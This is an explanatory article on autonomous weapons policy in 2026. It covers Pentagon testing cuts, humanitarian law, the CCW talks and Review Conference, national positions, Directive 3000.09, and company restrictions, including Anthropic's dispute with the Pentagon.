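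*Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n, quotes two former insiders on the cuts. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, called the office the last hurdle before a technology goes into use, and expects the cuts to let weaker systems through. Mark Cancian, who used to work with the office from inside the Pentagon, does not think testing has become ineffective, but he fears that some problems will now first appear in combat.

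Outsiders can now check less of this. On 30 July 2026 the office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that only people with a military access card can use. The Pentagon said enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is real, since an enemy who reads about a fault in a recognition model can paint his vehicles to exploit it, but it is a weaker reason for withdrawing summaries that had been public for decades. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter that publication helps ensure the faults get fixed, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon had already refused in 2023 to discuss how its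 directive applied to any particular weapon, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports.

On 12 June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions about a presidential order to revise the directive within 90 days (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops, and how the Pentagon balances speed against the risk of enemy manipulation. He also asked what protects civilians in countries that host American forces, whether allies know about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group employs anyone to analyse civilian harm.

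Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon has studied the risk that an enemy might provoke an accident on purpose. If a drone killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces, so an enemy could gain more from tricking the drone than from shooting it down. Testers can learn almost nothing about this risk from random trials. Gallego requested answers by 26 June, but a single senator cannot compel the Pentagon to give them.

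### When slow testing is the greater danger

Hegseth argues for speed because soldiers die while they wait. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of the threat and the lessons of the war with Iran. He named mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space as examples of different levels of risk, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon.

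This is more than impatience. If the enemy changes his jammers and decoys every three months, a test that takes six describes a war that has already ended. The two errors can be compared. Let D be the number of lives that a sound weapon would save each month, and T the months that testing takes. Let q be the chance that the weapon has a serious fault, H the deaths the fault would cause before anyone corrected it, and c the chance that the test finds it. Testing first saves lives on balance if

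q × c × H > D × T

Suppose an anti-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, but a serious fault would make it shoot down a transport aircraft carrying 100 people.

| Test | Deaths from delay | Test first if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One month, finds 80% of faults | 2 | 2.5% |
| Three months, finds 80% of faults | 6 | 7.5% |
| Three months, finds 50% of faults | 6 | 12% |

A slow test can do more harm than it prevents, as advocates of speed argue, but the table is a poor argument for cutting the test office. With too few testers, tests take longer or find less, and either result makes testing look not worth doing. An enemy who adapts every few months is a reason to have more testers, more ranges and more stored recordings, so that a useful test takes weeks. The memo also orders the services to share results, which helps for the same reason.

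Skipping tests can also delay a working weapon. To save money, the US Navy carried out few live firings of its Mark 14 torpedo before the Second World War. Submarine crews then found in combat that it ran about ten feet too deep, that its magnetic exploder was unreliable, and that its contact exploder often failed on a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, so the Navy did not correct them all until the autumn of 1943.

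An army can take a middle course between full testing and none by fielding a few weapons first. The memo allows interim and time-limited approvals where tests point to a low or manageable risk. Ten guns with a shared fault can do less damage than 1,000, so H is smaller while their crews collect evidence. But that evidence covers only the conditions in which the ten guns are used, so a summer in a desert would not reveal a fault that appears only in fog.

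## Rules that states and companies have set

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to other weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties: distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and taking feasible precautions to protect them. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, which sets out these duties in detail, but the basic duties still bind them as customary law.

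### What the law requires of any weapon

Under the protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An attack is disproportionate if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage.

A commander who uses a learned model needs test results to make that comparison. Suppose a group of drones will attack 50 objects, 2 per cent of the attacks will hit something civilian, and each such mistake will kill four people. The expected number of civilian deaths is 50 × 0.02 × 4 = 4. If the only evidence is 30 trials without a failure, the error rate could be as high as 10 per cent and the expected number of deaths as high as 20. The attack might be lawful at four deaths and unlawful at 20, and the commander doesn't know which figure is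 closer to the truth. Some lawyers would not count these deaths, because they apply the proportionality rule only to bystanders near a real target and treat misidentification as a separate question of precautions.

Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. With a piloted drone, it becomes apparent to the pilot. If jamming has cut the link, the drone's camera may record a red cross on the roof that no person sees. On one reading of the rule, the commander complied by taking every feasible precaution before launch. On a stricter reading, the commander should have chosen a weapon that somebody could still stop. The protocol partly supports the stricter reading, because it requires care in choosing the means of attack, but only as far as is feasible.

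These duties fall on people and states, not on software. A commander who sends a weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime. A commander who launches a weapon into a crowded town, knowing that it can't tell civilians from soldiers, may also commit one. The law is much weaker against an honest mistake that nobody foresaw. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who relied on a favourable test report would probably not be guilty if the model failed in fog. The state may still owe compensation, but the victims would have to show what happened, perhaps without any record of what the weapon detected.

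### What the expert group agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. A three-year mandate with 30 days of formal meetings led to a final report dated 4 September 2026.

According to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, the chair circulated a draft on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The chair called the result "monumental" when he presented it to the United Nations preparatory meeting. Both descriptions can be fair, because the group had never agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument until then.

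The table lists the main elements as the chair presented them and the failures that each could prevent.

| Element | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation based on what a weapon can do | A state avoids the rules by declaring a harmless purpose | Software that only proposes targets |
| Prohibitions based on humanitarian law | A force uses a weapon that it can't aim or contain | How many mistakes are too many |
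| Control and human judgement | Nobody directs the weapon | How much time and information a supervisor needs |
| Understanding of use and anticipated effects | A commander launches a weapon without knowing its limits | Faults that no test has revealed |
| Responsibility and accountability | Everyone involved blames the machine | How to prove what happened |

The characterisation kept the word "lethal". According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, most states wanted to delete it, but a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it because it was in the group's mandate and title. The word makes little difference for armed drones, since most of them can kill. The characterisation also excludes decision-support systems, which matters more. Under the characterisation, a person is still selecting the targets if an officer approves each one that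 software proposes, however quickly.

#### Anticipating and limiting effects

The July draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC saw this as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) confirms that the adopted version still restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Parties to Additional Protocol I must limit the effects of their attacks whatever the report's final wording.

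"Anticipated" and "limited" are different requirements. In the example of 1,000 weapons with one rare shared fault, the commander can anticipate one wrongful attack on average, but he has not limited the effects, because the worst case is 1,000 wrongful attacks. If he sends 20 drones at a time and waits for the results, the worst case is 20 per wave. A limit on numbers, time or area works even for a fault that nobody has discovered, whereas anticipating the effects requires some knowledge of the fault.

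It is unclear how precise the anticipation has to be. A commander might know from trials that about two attacks in 100 will go wrong without knowing which two. Artillery officers accept this kind of uncertainty, since they know how widely shells scatter but not where each one will land. But shells scatter around a point that someone chose, while a recognition model's mistakes may occur wherever a civilian object looks like a military one. A commander can therefore infer much less about who is in danger from a model's average error rate than from the scatter of shells.

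#### Control and human judgement

The report states that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and specifies how people are to exercise them. The group did not resolve the philosophical arguments about when such control is meaningful. On the last day, Türkiye said for the record that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand, for example to navigate or protect itself.

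This interpretation is reasonable for navigation but harder to defend for self-protection, because a drone could protect itself by turning away or by shooting at the threat. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement. The rule therefore addresses unsupervised weapons more clearly than supervisors who approve everything. An army could formally comply by putting an officer in front of the screen, and neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a minimum review time or a share of errors the officer must catch.

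#### Predictability and testing

The July draft required autonomous weapons to be tested in realistic and variable conditions and to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version contains none of those four terms, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. According to the chair, the final version includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

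The four missing terms cover different failures. A weapon is predictable if people know beforehand what it will do, and reliable if it does this consistently. It is explainable if someone can find out why it attacked a particular object, and traceable if investigators can reconstruct the attack and find the people responsible. Omitting "explainable" probably matters least, since current tools explain neural networks poorly and a strict requirement might have been impossible to meet. Omitting "reliable" matters more, because testers can measure reliability. Traceability would also have been fairly practical to require of weapons that return, since they can carry a recorder.

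The negotiators also removed references to design and development. A rule that covers only use takes effect when a force already owns the weapon and may be losing a battle without it. Many causes of failure arise much earlier, when engineers choose the training data, the reward and the firing threshold. States still have to carry out legal reviews of new weapons under existing law, and the report mentions these reviews, but Türkiye understands the reference to cover only those that each state is already required to conduct.

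Human Rights Watch reports that another cut narrowed the text's scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, while human rights law also governs the police, who may use force only when absolutely necessary. If a government put an autonomous gun on a border fence in peacetime, the narrower text would give people on the other side little protection.

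The report is not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers only to a state's existing obligations. Türkiye also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data, which outsiders would need for many kinds of independent checks.

### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two further rules. One would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and the reasoning is similar. Such a weapon can't detect whether the person who set it off is wounded, surrendering or a child. The rule would ban a sentry gun that fires at human shapes but not an interceptor that fires at missiles.

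The other proposal would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The chair's draft of December 2025 contained this restriction, but it was gone by July. Under the restriction, a weapon could not search by itself for civilian lorries that an army had borrowed or for a bridge that troops were using. An officer could still attack the bridge with a weapon he aimed himself.

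These two rules are easier to check than general phrases about control, because a reviewer can compare them with a weapon's list of target classes without first agreeing on an acceptable error rate. They also remove the hardest recognition tasks. But a weapon allowed to attack only tanks may still mistake a tractor for one, and the crew of a real tank may be trying to surrender. Infantry on foot now do much of the fighting in Ukraine, and an army that follows the ban on targeting people will lose some lawful attacks because it can't use self-guiding weapons against them under jamming.

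On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for rules. They warned that the world was close to crossing the "moral red line" of machines targeting humans autonomously. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that they did not call for a blanket ban, and that neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield. The moral objection would remain even if machines could recognise targets without error.

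### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties then had to decide what to do with the report at a conference that began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaign groups wanted a one-year mandate, as they explained in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

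The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument, and the group may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

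Whether a group is told to "negotiate" or "develop" a text has some practical effect. Delegates who negotiate a treaty can usually offer concessions for their governments, while experts who develop a text can leave every difficult point to their superiors. The new group has no mandate to negotiate, but neither did the earlier group, which still agreed on its elements. The new group also has no assurance that a completed text will bind anyone in 2028.

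#### A majority that cannot decide

Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states in favour, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 parties (55 per cent). At the Review Conference, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The counts may not all refer to the same proposal, so part of the increase could come from differences in counting.

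The CCW decides by consensus, so one party can block what the other 127 want. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and states frustrated with the CCW talks in Geneva have turned to it. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons that called for negotiating an instrument. The ICRC counts 163 states in support of that call. A year earlier, 156 states had voted in the committee for a weaker text. The version the General Assembly adopted asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

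Such resolutions do not bind states, and a government gives up little by voting for one. A state may vote for negotiations in New York and then accept a weaker mandate in Geneva to keep the military powers in the talks. The vote is better evidence that few governments want to defend autonomous weapons in public than that 163 governments would ratify a treaty.

### Why states disagree

States that want binding rules argue mainly that the rules are needed soon and that they would make each state's duties clearer. The technology is spreading during a war in Europe, and armies will be reluctant to give up weapons they have already bought and trained with. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches", in which each state would interpret the same general duties for itself. If one army accepts an error rate of 1 in 100 and its neighbour accepts 1 in 10,000, both can claim to respect the principle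 of distinction.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It says existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI. It accepts that human control is important but wants states to decide the forms and methods of control themselves. It also claims that such weapons can make war less harmful to civilians. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

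Russia is right that existing law already applies to these weapons, and nobody in Geneva disputes it. That doesn't make new rules unnecessary, because general duties can leave open how to test a weapon, how many mistakes are acceptable and how much time a supervisor needs. The ban on unnecessary suffering already applied to blinding lasers, for example, but the CCW's parties still adopted a specific prohibition in 1995.

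The United States also favours national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters. It argued in earlier papers for the expert group that better sensors and guidance could help soldiers protect civilians, and that a ban might prevent such uses. Israel has made much the same argument and opposed the proposal in November. The argument is strongest for defensive systems like Iron Dome, which few governments want to ban, and weaker for weapons that target people, where there is little public evidence that machines make fewer mistakes.

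In 2023 the United States issued a voluntary political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states endorsed. They agreed, among other things, to build systems that people can switch off if the systems behave in unintended ways. This safeguard works only if someone notices the problem in time and can still communicate with the weapon. The declaration leaves each state to judge its own compliance. In February 2026 China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign another joint declaration on military AI, as CIGI reports.

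#### China and Britain

China's position is between those of the two camps. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It defined unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, act without human control throughout their mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings so that their abilities grow beyond what humans expect.

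The last trait matches the popular idea of a weapon that exceeds its programming more closely than anything in the Western documents. But the definition is very narrow if a weapon must have all five traits. A drone with an off switch would escape the ban even if it always finished its attack before anyone could press the switch, and so would a drone whose model no longer learns. China could support this ban and keep developing almost every weapon an army would want. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, it supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

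Britain's defence ministry said in its 2022 AI policy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Its 2024 directive on dependable AI requires senior officers to take named responsibility for AI projects. This helps to prevent the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer from each assuming that someone else has checked the system. The directive does not set a minimum level of human involvement for any particular weapon.

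In the Geneva talks, Britain has avoided saying clearly whether it supports a treaty. It was not among the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later it called for a new mandate that would "command broad support" and preserve the consensus. This approach keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, but it also lets either of them control how fast the talks move.

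#### A treaty without the military powers

If the new mandate fails, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Campaigners took this route after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, which led to the 1997 mine treaty. The General Assembly used a majority vote to open the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that moving the discussion of autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive.

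Earlier weapons bans have had mixed results. The mine treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines, and even some states outside it used fewer because of it. But Russia, China and the United States never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the nuclear ban. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably work best against weapons of modest military value, and least well in a war where one side relies on autonomous weapons to get past jamming.

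A treaty could still affect companies and allies outside it, even if inspectors never read the weapons' software. A bank in a member state might refuse to finance a company that makes prohibited weapons, and a member's army might refuse to host an ally's weapons if the treaty prohibits them.

### The American rules

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has explained in Geneva that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not always mean manual control. Under this interpretation, a commander may exercise judgement by choosing when and where to launch, and nobody has to approve each target.

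The directive addresses several failures that learned models cause. Its tests are meant to find unwanted behaviour, and its limits on time and area contain behaviour that the tests missed. Its senior review makes named officials responsible for a decision that engineers might otherwise make alone, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover a language model that ranks targets for an officer, because the model is not a weapon. It also binds only the Pentagon, whose leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

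In a memorandum called NSPM-11, the president ordered that the directive be revised within 90 days. Senator Gallego asked about the order on 12 June 2026, so the deadline was no later than 10 September. Until the Pentagon publishes a replacement, the 2023 version remains the public statement of its rules. Congress should learn of any change before the public does, because a defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of making one.

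The new version could shorten the process without weakening the evidence, for instance by exempting more systems that shoot only at drones and missiles. Their targets are easy to describe, and delay can lead to deaths. Removing the requirement to test against an enemy who adapts would weaken the evidence, because that requirement addresses deliberate deception more directly than anything else in the directive. Changing the phrase about human judgement might matter less than either of these changes, because the current phrase already permits weapons that choose their own targets.

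The targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 covers how commanders and their staffs should plan attacks, whereas the directive governs which weapons the Pentagon may develop and field. The doctrine keeps commanders legally responsible, which makes it harder for them to blame the software, but it doesn't give them more time to notice the software's mistakes.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. A single command could collect failure reports from every unit and withdraw a faulty model from all of them at once, which would help when identical weapons share a fault. It could also spread a faulty model faster than separate services would. Which effect is greater will depend on whether commanders have to show that their weapons work before fielding them in large numbers.

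Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by writing them into the annual defence bill, which was still pending in late November 2026. A secretary who dropped a requirement from the directive would then still be bound by the statute. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year already requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These reports help legislators find out that a weapon has failed, but they arrive after the decision to field it.

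### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their software, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop either prohibition.

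On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to switch. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label can exclude a supplier from military contracts, and the government had previously reserved it for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said it had not accepted the offer.

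The Pentagon replied that it had no plan to use AI unlawfully, and that decisions about military operations belong to the government, not a supplier. Officials did not want to ask a company for permission during a crisis. In court, the government added that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during an operation if it thought the military had violated one of the company's restrictions.

The Pentagon's argument about democracy is serious. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a country would be in a strange position if each of its suppliers could veto its strategy. But "any lawful use" is an adequate standard only if the law settles whether a use is safe, and the law sets no acceptable failure rate for a learned model. The company that trained the model knows more about its weaknesses than the officer who receives it. It can warn against unsafe uses without taking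 over the government's foreign policy, just as a manufacturer can say that a fuze should not be used below −40 degrees. Anthropic would have had a stronger case if it had published the failure rate it considered acceptable and the results that fell short of it.

The dispute went to two courts. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation. She found it likely that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another law, and scheduled a quick hearing. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to use in a weapon. Their rulings left Anthropic free to work with other agencies but excluded from Pentagon contracts while the cases continued.

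Anthropic's limit keeps a model that can make confident mistakes from choosing and attacking targets alone. It does not cover Claude's reported work on target lists, because a human officer approves the strike, even if the officer has no time to check how the targets were ranked.

### Other companies' terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's was collapsing. It announced that its models would not direct autonomous weapons, but the published contract language prohibits this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09, which is Department policy, does not require a human to approve every attack. OpenAI's limit therefore depends partly on a directive that the Pentagon was about to rewrite.

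OpenAI also relies on a technical limit. It provides its models only through the cloud, not for installation on a weapon. If a drone's radio link is jammed during its final approach, the drone can't reach the cloud, so the model can't choose a target then. This limit works even if people disagree about what human control means. But a model in the cloud could still pick the target before take-off, and a smaller model on board could then carry out the attack.

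Other companies have looser terms or have changed them. In February 2025 Google revised its principles to remove a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised in 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, but made an exception for existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Their pledge mainly addresses customers who attach guns to robots that weren't designed or tested to carry them.

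Even strict terms affect only the models that a company controls. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see a breach of the licence or switch the model off. The recognition software in a cheap drone doesn't need a large language model, and its makers may be a small firm or a few soldiers with a laptop. Company terms are most effective for large models that run on the company's servers. At present, these models are more likely to help headquarters staff choose targets than to steer a drone into a target.
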